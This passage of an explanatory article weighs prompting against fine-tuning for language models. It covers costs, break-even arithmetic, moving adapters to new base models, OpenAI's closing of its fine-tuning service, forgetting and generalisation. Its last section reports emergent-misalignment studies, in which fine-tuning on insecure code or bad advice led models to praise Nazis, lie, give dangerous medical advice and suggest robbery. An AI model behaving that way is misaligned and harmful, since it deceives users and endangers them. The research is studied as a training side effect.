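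The team then has to find out whether the new model is better. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht describes the difficulty Airbnb, the home-rental company, had with this. Its engineers used language models both to write reference answers and to grade outputs. About three quarters of the reference answers changed from one run to the next on identical inputs, and the same LLM judge's scores drifted by about 1%, while the improvements the engineers were looking for were only 1% to 3%. They responded by storing every reference answer and score and reusing them whenever the input had not changed. This makes the evaluation repeatable and cheaper, but it does not correct mistaken scores.

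Fixing a fine-tuned model adds the cost of retraining each time. At Airbnb, training a high-rank adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model took days, and any change to the weights could break answers that had been right. The engineers now fix single bugs with "micro adapters" of rank below 50, which train in under an hour on one GPU. Each patch must pass a regression test before release, and the engineers send its uncertain outputs to human reviewers. Patches can also interfere with one another, and a change further up the system requires retesting every loaded patch. Developers also face a recurring cost when a base model is retired, because they have to start from a new one.

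Prompts need testing too. Writing the 185 test questions calculated from Hoeffding's inequality for a single prompt takes the same work whichever method the shop uses, and rewording a system prompt can also make right answers wrong. The extra labour in fine-tuning is mainly preparing the training examples and maintaining the trained model.

### A $40 million fine-tune

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, has published figures that separate the final training run from the rest of the work. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes how the company trained its model Thomson-1.0-Large from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Chinese model. The company updated all the weights, which would take about 6.4 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per weight, not counting activations.

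The final run lasted three weeks and cost under $450,000 in GPU time by the team's own estimate. That was about 1% of the project's total cost of about $40 million, which included staff, computing, legal and other experts, and outside vendors. A team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists used no more than 368 GPUs at a time. On the company's own benchmarks, the average score rose from 73.0% for the base model to 78.5%.

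Chen and colleagues say that most of the $40 million went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse, so the sum is not the price of one more model of the same kind. They also say that the spending took place over a much longer period than the three months in which the company developed this model. SiliconANGLE, a trade publication, gives the period as two years. The company's announcement (Thomson Reuters, 2026) describes the same sum more simply as an investment "to train Thomson", covering talent and compute. A reader could fairly quote either $450,000 or $40 million as the cost of this fine-tune, figures that differ by a factor of about 90.

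### What a prompt costs

A prompt takes no training, but the developer pays for it on every call. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens. A 2,000-token system prompt therefore adds 2 cents to each call, or $20,000 over a million calls.

Caching reduces this cost. When many calls begin with the same text, the supplier can store the results of processing it and reuse them. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens on its recent models, so the same 2,000 tokens cost a fifth of a cent. This works only if the beginning of the prompt stays identical and calls come often enough that the stored results are still there. Storing them costs more than ordinary input, at $12.50 per million tokens on GPT-6 Astra, so a shop with a few calls a day might pay that higher price repeatedly and save nothing.

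Writing the prompt also takes labour, which published accounts tend to leave out. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) reports an experiment on a banking benchmark in which the instructions were adapted to each model's failures. One version also passed difficult situations to a larger model. The experiment's costs cover running the models but not the developer's time. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which is the same evaluation work that fine-tuning requires.

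### When a fine-tune pays for itself

One common reason to fine-tune is to move long instructions out of the prompt and into the weights. If the fine-tune costs F, removes T tokens from each call, and each token costs p, it pays for itself after n calls:

n = F / (T · p)

For illustration, if a $500 fine-tune removes 2,000 tokens from each prompt at $1 per million tokens, each call saves $0.002 and the developer breaks even after 250,000 calls. If the supplier caches those tokens at a tenth of the price, each call saves only $0.0002, and breaking even takes 2.5 million calls. A shop that answers 200 messages a day would need more than three years to break even without caching and 34 years with it, and the supplier would probably retire the base model before then.

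Adding the $7,500 of labour from the earlier example raises the two figures to 4 million and 40 million calls. The lamp shop's actual system prompt has only about 35 tokens, so there is almost nothing to remove from it.

The formula also assumes that the fine-tuned model costs the same to run as the original, which is often false on hosted services. OpenAI charges twice as much per token for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini as for the standard model. OpenAI's fine-tuning service is closing, but its prices show how the surcharge can reverse the result. Suppose each call has 2,000 tokens of instructions, a 300-token customer message and a 100-token answer, and fine-tuning makes the instructions unnecessary.

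| Model | Cost per million calls |
|---|---|
| Standard model, full prompt, no caching | $1,080 |
| Standard model, full prompt, instructions cached | $480 |
| Fine-tuned model, message only | $560 |

Without caching, the fine-tune saves $520 per million calls and recovers its $500 after about 960,000 calls. With caching, it costs more than the prompt on every call, so it never pays for itself. A developer might still want it because it answers better or faster.

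### Airbnb's classifier

Savings can be much larger when fine-tuning lets a small model replace a large one. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, report such a case in a 2026 benchmark from Airbnb. The task was to detect content that breaks the company's rules on transparent pricing and payment. The system handles thousands of requests a minute and must return a score within 200 milliseconds, because it decides whether content can go online.

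They fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, a small open-weight Google model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of examples from Airbnb. They compared it with larger open-weight models and proprietary ones on 10,000 examples kept out of the training data. Every model received the same prompt of about 400 words. In a second test, the prompt was 2,700 words long and included worked examples and common mistakes.

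The measure of quality was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking items the model flags). Fine-tuning raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. With the short prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of 0.88. The long prompt raised the proprietary generative models' scores by one to three points, so they roughly matched the fine-tuned model. It only modestly helped the models that were fast enough for the job.

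The difference in speed was larger. The fine-tuned model's median response took 35 milliseconds, and 99% of its responses arrived within about 85 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900 milliseconds at the median, which was too slow for this job.

Which option was cheaper depended on traffic, because a rented GPU costs the same whether or not it is busy, while proprietary models are billed by the token. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were cheaper than the GPU. At thousands a minute, they cost about a hundred times as much, and the long prompt added 20% to 40%. Cheaper proprietary models still cost nearly five times as much as the GPU and were less accurate. Fifteen requests a minute is 21,600 a day, about a hundred times the traffic of a shop that gets 200 messages a day.

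Airbnb's engineers were testing their own system, built with an internal tool that the article promotes, on data that outsiders cannot check. Some of their choices favoured the proprietary models, such as assuming that 71% of those models' input tokens would come from the cache, more than they saw in practice. Their scoring method probably favoured their own model, because they tried different cut-offs for models that return a score and reported the best F1, while most proprietary models gave only a verdict and so got one fixed result. They say that ranking the models by accuracy gives almost the same order.

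The training data may have given the fine-tuned model a further advantage. The model learned from hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's examples, and if the test labels came from the same process, it could have learned how Airbnb decides borderline cases. The prompted models had to infer this from a prompt of 400 or 2,700 words. They all got the same two prompts, and Nambiar's experiment suggests that they might have done better with instructions adapted to each model.

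The hundredfold saving is in serving costs (GPU rental versus token charges) and excludes the cost of labelling and training. A company with this much traffic would probably recover that cost quickly, but a smaller one could not assume so. Most of the saving comes from using a small model, which would have been just as cheap to run without fine-tuning, though fine-tuning made it accurate enough to use. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a frontier model with a good prompt for tasks that have little traffic or change from week to week.

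## Transfer experiments: moving a fine-tune or a prompt to another model

Developers who rent a model have to replace it when the supplier retires it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so developers who wrote prompts for that version had about sixteen months before they had to move them to another model. The usual complaint about fine-tuning is that a fine-tune can't be moved to another model, so the developer has to train again from the beginning.

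### Why a weight change belongs to its base model

A fine-tune is a set of changes to particular weights, and a new model often lacks weights in the same places. *Heirloom* (2026) studies adapters that a phone trains on its owner's data, and describes an upgrade from Qwen3-1.7B to a model with fewer layers. Three in four of the new model's layers use a different kind of attention with other weight matrices, so much of the old adapter has no corresponding weights to change.

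Even when the shapes match, two networks can do the same calculation with their hidden units (the intermediate numbers that a layer computes) in a different order. For example, network A multiplies an input x by a matrix W to get two hidden units h, then multiplies h by V to get one output. Network B below is network A with its hidden units swapped, so the rows of W and the entries of V have changed places, but both networks give the same output for every input. Suppose fine-tuning network A produces a ΔW with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and a developer adds it to W in both networks.

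| For the input x = (1, 1) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W | (1, 0) and (0, 2) | (0, 2) and (1, 0) |
| V | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| h | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Rows of W + ΔW | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 2) and (1, 0) |
| New h | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| New output | 4 | 0 |

The same ΔW raises A's output by 3 and lowers B's by 1. If the developer knew about the swap, they could swap the rows of ΔW too, and B's output would also rise to 4. But the number of possible orders for a layer with 8,192 hidden units has about 28,500 digits, and two models that were trained separately may not have matching units. *Re-basin* methods search for the best match between two models' units, and *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tunes.

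Attention layers allow even more freedom, because an attention score is the product of two vectors and stays the same when both are rotated by the same amount. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) used this to study adapters trained for the same task on separately pretrained models. They proved that if each model's internal orientation is random, the weight changes from two such adapters should be almost at right angles. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the typical cosine between them would be at most about 0.007, where 1 means the same direction. They assumed the random orientation, and they ran their tests on image models.

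In those tests, several models each received the sum of all the models' adapters. Average accuracy was nearly the same as when each model had only its own adapter, so the other models' adapters did little harm and presumably little good. If language models behave the same way, an adapter moved to an unrelated model will mostly do nothing.

### Adding an old fine-tune to a new version

When the new model is the old one with some further training, the hidden units should mostly stay in the same positions. The crudest method, adding the old ΔW unchanged to the new weights, might then work.

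In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this with Mistral-7B. They trained LoRA adapters for several tasks, then simulated a new release by training the base model further on a general instruction dataset. The table shows percent accuracy on four of the tasks.

| Task | Updated model alone | With the old adapter | With a newly trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 87.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
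| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 75.1 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.1 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.2 | 41.3 | 35.0 |

Without further training, the old adapters scored within about a point of new ones on three tasks and scored higher on the fourth.

The explanation in the paper is less convincing than the results. Khan and colleagues found that the difference between an old adapter and a new one was 79 to 194 times smaller than the weights of the patched model, and concluded that it was negligible. But an adapter is normally tiny compared with the weights it modifies, even one that raises a score from 15% to 35%. By the same argument, the adapter itself would be negligible, and the developer could leave it out. A better test would compare the difference with the size of the adapter.

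Their updates were also deliberately mild. *ReLoRA* (2026) argues that reusing old adapters directly may miss how changes to the base model interact with the task, and its method re-adapts them using a record of those changes.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, used real releases, the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Meta published each as a pretrained base and as an "Instruct" version that it had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers subtracted the weights of the 3.0 base from those of 3.0 Instruct and added the difference to the weights of the 3.1 base.

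| Model | GSM8K | MATH (harder mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base with the 3.0 fine-tune | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 |

The fine-tune clearly transferred, since it more than doubled the 3.1 base's score for following instructions. But the resulting model resembles Llama 3.0 Instruct more than 3.1 Instruct, especially in mathematics. A developer who hoped to benefit from the newer base would have gained little beyond better instruction following. In the reverse experiment, applying the 3.1 fine-tune to the 3.0 base raised its MATH score from 17.3 to 44.7. Most of the newer release's advantage in mathematics therefore seems to come from Meta's fine-tuning rather than the base.

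In a test closer to what an outside developer would do, Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 16,700 Turkish examples, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 30.8 to 43.2. Adding the same weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised its score from 27.7 to 43.2. The same method added 4.7 points for Malagasy but lowered the score for Sinhala by 0.7, because Llama 3.1 already scored 33.0 without the change and the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 had reached only 29.0.

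### How closely related the models must be

To find out when the method fails, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints (saved copies) from the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from the long main stage of pretraining, and 4 and 5 from a short final stage on higher-quality data. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics problems and then moved the weight changes between checkpoints. The results for checkpoint 5 follow.

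| Weight change added to checkpoint 5 | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From checkpoint 1 | 19.6% |
| From checkpoint 2 | 17.3% |
| From checkpoint 3 | 70.3% |
| From checkpoint 4 | 77.1% |
| Its own | 75.5% |

On checkpoint 5, the fine-tune from checkpoint 4 worked slightly better than checkpoint 5's own, while those from checkpoints 1 and 2 cut the score by more than two thirds. All five checkpoints share an architecture and come from the same training run, so these similarities don't guarantee that a fine-tune will transfer. Lin and colleagues suggest, based on the pattern of scores, that transfer works when a straight line between the two models' weights doesn't pass through a region of bad performance.

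Version numbers don't show how far apart two releases are. Llama 3.0 and 3.1 were close enough for a weight change to transfer, but the only safe way to check a pair is to add the change and run the tests. This takes little compute, and further fine-tuning can repair a bad result. Adding the change from checkpoint 1 damaged checkpoint 5, but when the researchers continued fine-tuning from there, the model reached 78.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning had reached 75.5%, though the recycled change had already been through one round of training on the same problems.

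Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, also use the old adapter as a starting point. They moved adapters from Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also accepts images. They ran the same text through both models and fitted a matrix T that converts the new model's internal vectors into the old one's. The old adapter then receives vectors like those it was trained on, and training continues. After training, the developer can multiply T into the adapter's matrix A, so the conversion doesn't slow the model down.

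On ten text tasks, the transferred adapters averaged 83.3% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for new adapters that started from random numbers. In a separate comparison, the matrix T accounted for 0.66 points. Both kinds trained at the same learning rate, which might suit a partly trained adapter better than a new one. The gain is small for two models this similar, and the method requires them to have the same tokens in the same positions and layers that correspond one to one. Dinh and colleagues did not study other families such as Llama, where neither condition holds by default.

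### Moving an adapter to another model family

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-LoRA* that they can move adapters between model families without training or data. They find the main directions in each model's weight matrices, align the old model's directions with the new one's, and project the adapter's weight change onto the aligned directions. This takes 20 minutes on an ordinary GPU. They tested it on Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and two Qwen2.5 models, with four multiple-choice benchmarks.

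The paper's text reports an average relative gain of 0.848% for moved adapters and 0.976% for adapters trained directly on the new model, and describes the two as close. However, the sixteen results in its main table average about 0.67% for moved adapters and 1.32% for directly trained ones. Two results on one benchmark, for Llama and Gemma, account for 80% of the moved adapters' total gain. Twelve of the sixteen are within 0.3% of the unmodified model, including four with no change, which is roughly what one would expect from an adapter that does nothing.

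The benchmarks were also poorly suited to measuring transfer, because direct training made so little difference on most of them that even a perfect transfer would be hard to detect.

The published formula is also flawed. The least-squares step that aligns the old directions with the new ones has an exact solution, so the "aligned" directions are the new model's own. The formula then projects the old weight change onto them without rearranging it, so it would not even undo the swap in the two-unit example. The multiplication is also undefined when the two matrices have different shapes. The code may differ from the formula, but the paper is weak evidence that weight changes can transfer between model families.

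*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) matches the effect of a weight change on the models' internal activations instead of matching the weights. This approach fits the theory better, and the paper reports successful transfer between models of different widths.

### Training the new model on the old one's answers

A developer can avoid the problem of matching weights by moving the behaviour instead. If the original training examples still exist, the simplest way is to fine-tune the new model on them. For the lamp shop's 3,000 conversations, a run costs between about $1 and $86 at the prices in the last section. This is harder if somebody has deleted the examples, or if a company that hosts fine-tuned models was never allowed to keep its clients' data.

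*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for moving an adapter to a new model without keeping the full original training data. It keeps only five examples of the task. The new model writes more questions like them, and a filter discards those that don't resemble the original data. The old model, with its adapter, answers the remaining questions, and a new adapter learns to give the same answers. The developer has to train the filter while the original data is still available.

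The researchers moved adapters from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B, from Gemma 2B to Gemma 7B, and from Llama 2 7B to Gemma 7B. The move from Llama to Gemma raised Gemma's average accuracy on 27 reasoning tasks from 37.8% to 44.1% or 45.4%, depending on which model they used for the filter. The original Llama adapter had scored 43.3%. Moving between families worked about as well as moving within one, as expected if only questions and answers pass between the models.

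Training on the generated questions raised the score more than filtering them did. In the transfer between the two Llama models, the larger model scored 37.9% without an adapter, 42.0% after training on unfiltered questions and 43.4% after training on filtered ones. Using random Wikipedia text instead of the questions gave 37.3%, no improvement.

Wang, Ghosh and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the new adapter beat both the old adapter and the unmodified new model on average. Their main results don't compare it with an adapter trained on the new model from the original data, which is the comparison a developer would most want. In one failed task, which asked what a pronoun refers to, the new model wrote questions that copied the form of the examples but had no correct option. Using fifteen examples instead of five raised performance on that task by 13%.

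Transferring a fine-tune sometimes added little. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 19.6%, while Gemma 7B scored 40.6% with no fine-tuning and 42.3% at best after the transfer. As with Sinhala, the new model already scored higher than the old fine-tuned one, so a developer should test the new model without any fine-tune before transferring one.

The method took about ten hours per task on one GPU, far longer than adding two sets of weights. The old model must also be running, so the transfer has to happen before the supplier turns that model off. *Heirloom* uses a similar method for phones, where the new adapter learns from the old personal model.

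### Whether a prompt's effect carries over

The lamp shop's system prompt will run on any language model, so critics who say that prompts don't transfer are making a weaker claim than when they say it about fine-tunes. They mean that the prompt works less well than it did before, or less well than another prompt would.

A prompt written for one model is likely to work differently on another. The shop's prompt asks for a "brief" answer without giving a length, and each maker trains different defaults. A prompt may also contain corrections for one model's bad habits. If the shop added "Don't apologise" because the old model kept apologising, that instruction may make the new model sound cold. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* extends its warning about changing models to other sizes and versions of the same model, but it gives the warning as a reason for its study,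 not as a result.

Not Diamond's *Weaker models, stronger results* reports scores on a public test of sorting users' requests by intent. The same prompt scored 93% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86.75% with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the company optimised the prompt for Flash, that model scored 97.5%. Not Diamond sells software that adapts prompts to models, so it has an interest in showing that prompts need adapting.

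Flash may be the weaker model, but that can't fully explain the first drop, because in the second result Flash scored more than ten points higher with the new prompt than with the old one. The old prompt may also have lowered Pro's score, which could be tested by running the new prompt on both models. If Pro improved just as much, the new prompt would be better in general rather than particularly suited to Flash.

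Nambiar's banking experiment starts from a similar observation: different models can be prone to different failures when given the same prompt. The experiment measured success on held-out tasks at three levels of spending, but one configuration also relied on a larger model, so the headline saving doesn't measure the effect of prompt transfer alone.

Airbnb's benchmark, however, gives some evidence that a prompt can transfer between models. Gibson and Elmalaha gave every model the same long prompt, and it helped all the proprietary generative ones, probably because the worked examples and common mistakes it lists are information about the task that any capable model can use. Layout seems to transfer less well, since the rewording experiments show that how well a format works on one model only weakly predicts how well it works on another.

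This evidence on prompts is more limited than the evidence on fine-tunes. Researchers could adapt the OLMo experiment to prompts by optimising one prompt on each of five models, running all five prompts on every model, and comparing each model's own prompt with the other four. That would distinguish prompts that work well in general from those that work well only for one model.

Soft prompts, like adapters, are hard to move to another model because they consist of vectors for one model's internal coordinates. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that found reusing them on another model possible but challenging. *Trans-LoRA* again retrained instead. It trained a new soft prompt for Gemma 7B, using a Gemma 2B model with its own soft prompt as the teacher. Gemma 7B scored 42.9% on the reasoning tasks with the new soft prompt, up from 37.8% without one.

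### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

Adding an old weight change to a new model requires access to the weights of both models. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its supplier don't have that access. They can keep their training examples and save the model's answers, but they depend on the supplier to train and run any fine-tuned model.

OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning in three steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

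In April 2026 OpenAI set October 23 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models. It recommended newer base models as replacements, such as GPT-5.4 nano for GPT-4.1 nano. A base model only partly replaces a fine-tune, because the customer has to reproduce the trained behaviour with a prompt or train another model elsewhere. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down most models, at least three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews.

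The deprecations page gives no reason for closing the service, but customers on OpenAI's developer forum guessed at some. In the thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer who had received the company's email suggested that OpenAI wanted to save money, and added that the decision hurt the main appeal of its services. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one person thought fine-tuning might return when the company had computing power to spare.

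A third developer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired that model. The same person pointed out that OpenAI already limited supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning to o4-mini. Another replied that o4-mini's shutdown date had been "the first sign that fine-tuning was doomed".

Developers can still fine-tune open-weight models. Thinking Machines rents out training for them, and Airbnb trains and hosts its own. A company that holds a copy of the base model and the adapter can run them for as long as it likes, so it can wait to switch until it sees a benefit in a new model, rather than having to switch by a supplier's deadline.

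OpenAI also scheduled a November 30, 2026 closure for a feature that let customers store reusable prompts on its platform. It recommended that customers copy the prompt text into their own code.

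## Training experiments: how fine-tuning on one task changes behaviour on others

Developers who fine-tune a model have to check what else the training changes. The model may lose skills it had before. It may learn its task but fail when the rules change slightly, or behave differently in unrelated conversations. These side effects last as long as the new weights are in use, whereas a developer can undo a prompt's side effects by deleting the prompt.

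### Forgetting old skills

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by training Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, on code or mathematics and then testing it on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school science. After training on programming questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on the multiple-choice questions, while a model with a rank-64 LoRA adapter averaged 50.9%. The adapter model also learned less about programming, scoring 41.7% on a programming test after four passes through the data, compared with a best score of 49.7% for full fine-tuning.

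A rank-256 LoRA adapter matched full fine-tuning at programming and forgot less. In mathematics, it forgot almost as much, and full fine-tuning gave the better balance between learning and forgetting. Longer training tended to make forgetting worse with both methods. LoRA therefore reduces forgetting in some cases, but not reliably.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one they found was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the base model gives answer y with probability p₀(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability p(y), then

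KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ_y p₀(y) · ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

Suppose a customer asks the lamp shop which bulb to buy, and two answers are correct: "E14" and "small screw cap".

| | Probability of "E14" | Probability of "small screw cap" | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fine-tune A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.36 |

For fine-tune B, the sum is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36. All three models are always right, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding implies that fine-tune B will have forgotten more of its other skills. The measurement needs only prompts from the new task, which is convenient because nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning.

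In one experiment, researchers trained a small image network to name any even digit when shown an even one and any odd digit when shown an odd one, and tracked how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence, which measured how much training had changed the network's output probabilities, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

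This helps to explain a difference between training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings to compare methods at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, which were already fairly probable, whereas supervised examples can come from anywhere. If the shop's staff always write "small screw cap", supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards fine-tune B, but a reward for correct answers does not.

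The source of the training answers seems to affect forgetting more than the algorithm does. For the digit task, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the base model's behaviour, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On science questions, they trained a model only on its own correct answers, without penalising the wrong ones, and it kept its old skills about as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning. The shop might therefore do better to have the model draft replies and train it on those that staff approve.

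The researchers don't know why a large divergence on a new task would damage old skills, and they did not test frontier models. Their proof that reinforcement learning finds the closest solution uses the divergence with the two models swapped, KL(p ‖ p₀), which has a different value (1.15 for fine-tune B). This mismatch may not matter much, because the swapped version still explained 93% of the variation in the digit task.

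### When the rules of a task change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules changed after training. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that accepts images. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time.

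The researchers also changed the model's inputs between training and testing. The model trained on black cards and was tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and was tested on routes in other cities. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised training. The table shows percentage scores under the changed conditions.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
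|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation in text, new rule | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Card game with images, new rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation with images, new rule | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning made every score worse. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be explained by simple confusion, since random guesses among a handful of moves would probably score higher. The model most likely kept giving compass directions even though the prompt now asked for something else. If so, fine-tuning made the model less responsive to its prompt.

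Reinforcement learning had help from a checking program, which the paper's title does not mention. The program flagged wrong answers, and the model could try again. The score on the card game's new rule rose by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round. Reinforcement learning failed completely when the researchers skipped the supervised stage, because the untrained model rambled and the program could not find an answer to score. It also could not fix a model that had already had too much supervised training.

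Later studies attribute much of supervised fine-tuning's poor generalization to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) blames training on one fixed prompt. If the rule in the prompt never changes during training, a model can get every answer right without using it. Models fine-tuned on varied prompts could handle new instructions. Adding written-out reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems, and combining varied prompts with reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

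*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning (RL) when its dataset is large enough to cover more ways of solving the problems. The base model also generalised much better from examples written by an RL-trained version of itself than from examples written by the stronger Qwen3-14B, which is consistent with the idea that training on answers close to the model's own does less harm.

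The failure that Chu and colleagues found therefore comes from narrow training data and isn't inherent to supervised fine-tuning. It still limits OpenAI's advice to put the same instructions in every training example. That advice works for a shop whose instructions will stay the same, but a shop that expects to change its refund policy should vary the policy in its training prompts, with answers to match, so that the model learns to use the policy it is given.

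### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it behaves in unrelated conversations. In a study reported in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. When asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

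*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets on which models were also trained. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Because the teaching version's answers were identical to those in the harmful dataset, this result shows that what the model learned from them depended on the prompts.

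The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions its researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 neutral sentence openings for models to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. An LLM judge scored the completions from 0 to 10.

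Harmless fine-tuning data can also weaken a model's safety training, so each insecure-code model was compared with one trained on secure code. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code model scored than the secure-code one in two training runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
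| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Seven other open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, did not become less aligned after training on insecure code, but GPT-4o did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found lower alignment after this training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. Large models therefore seem more susceptible to this dataset.

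Training on bad advice can cause more misalignment than training on insecure code, including in smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, but never after training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each of these datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

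Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, even with a rank-1 adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports the effect but finds it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The results across models and datasets fit both descriptions, because many setups can produce the effect, but the rate measured in one setup is a poor guide to the rate in another.

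### Why narrow training might spread

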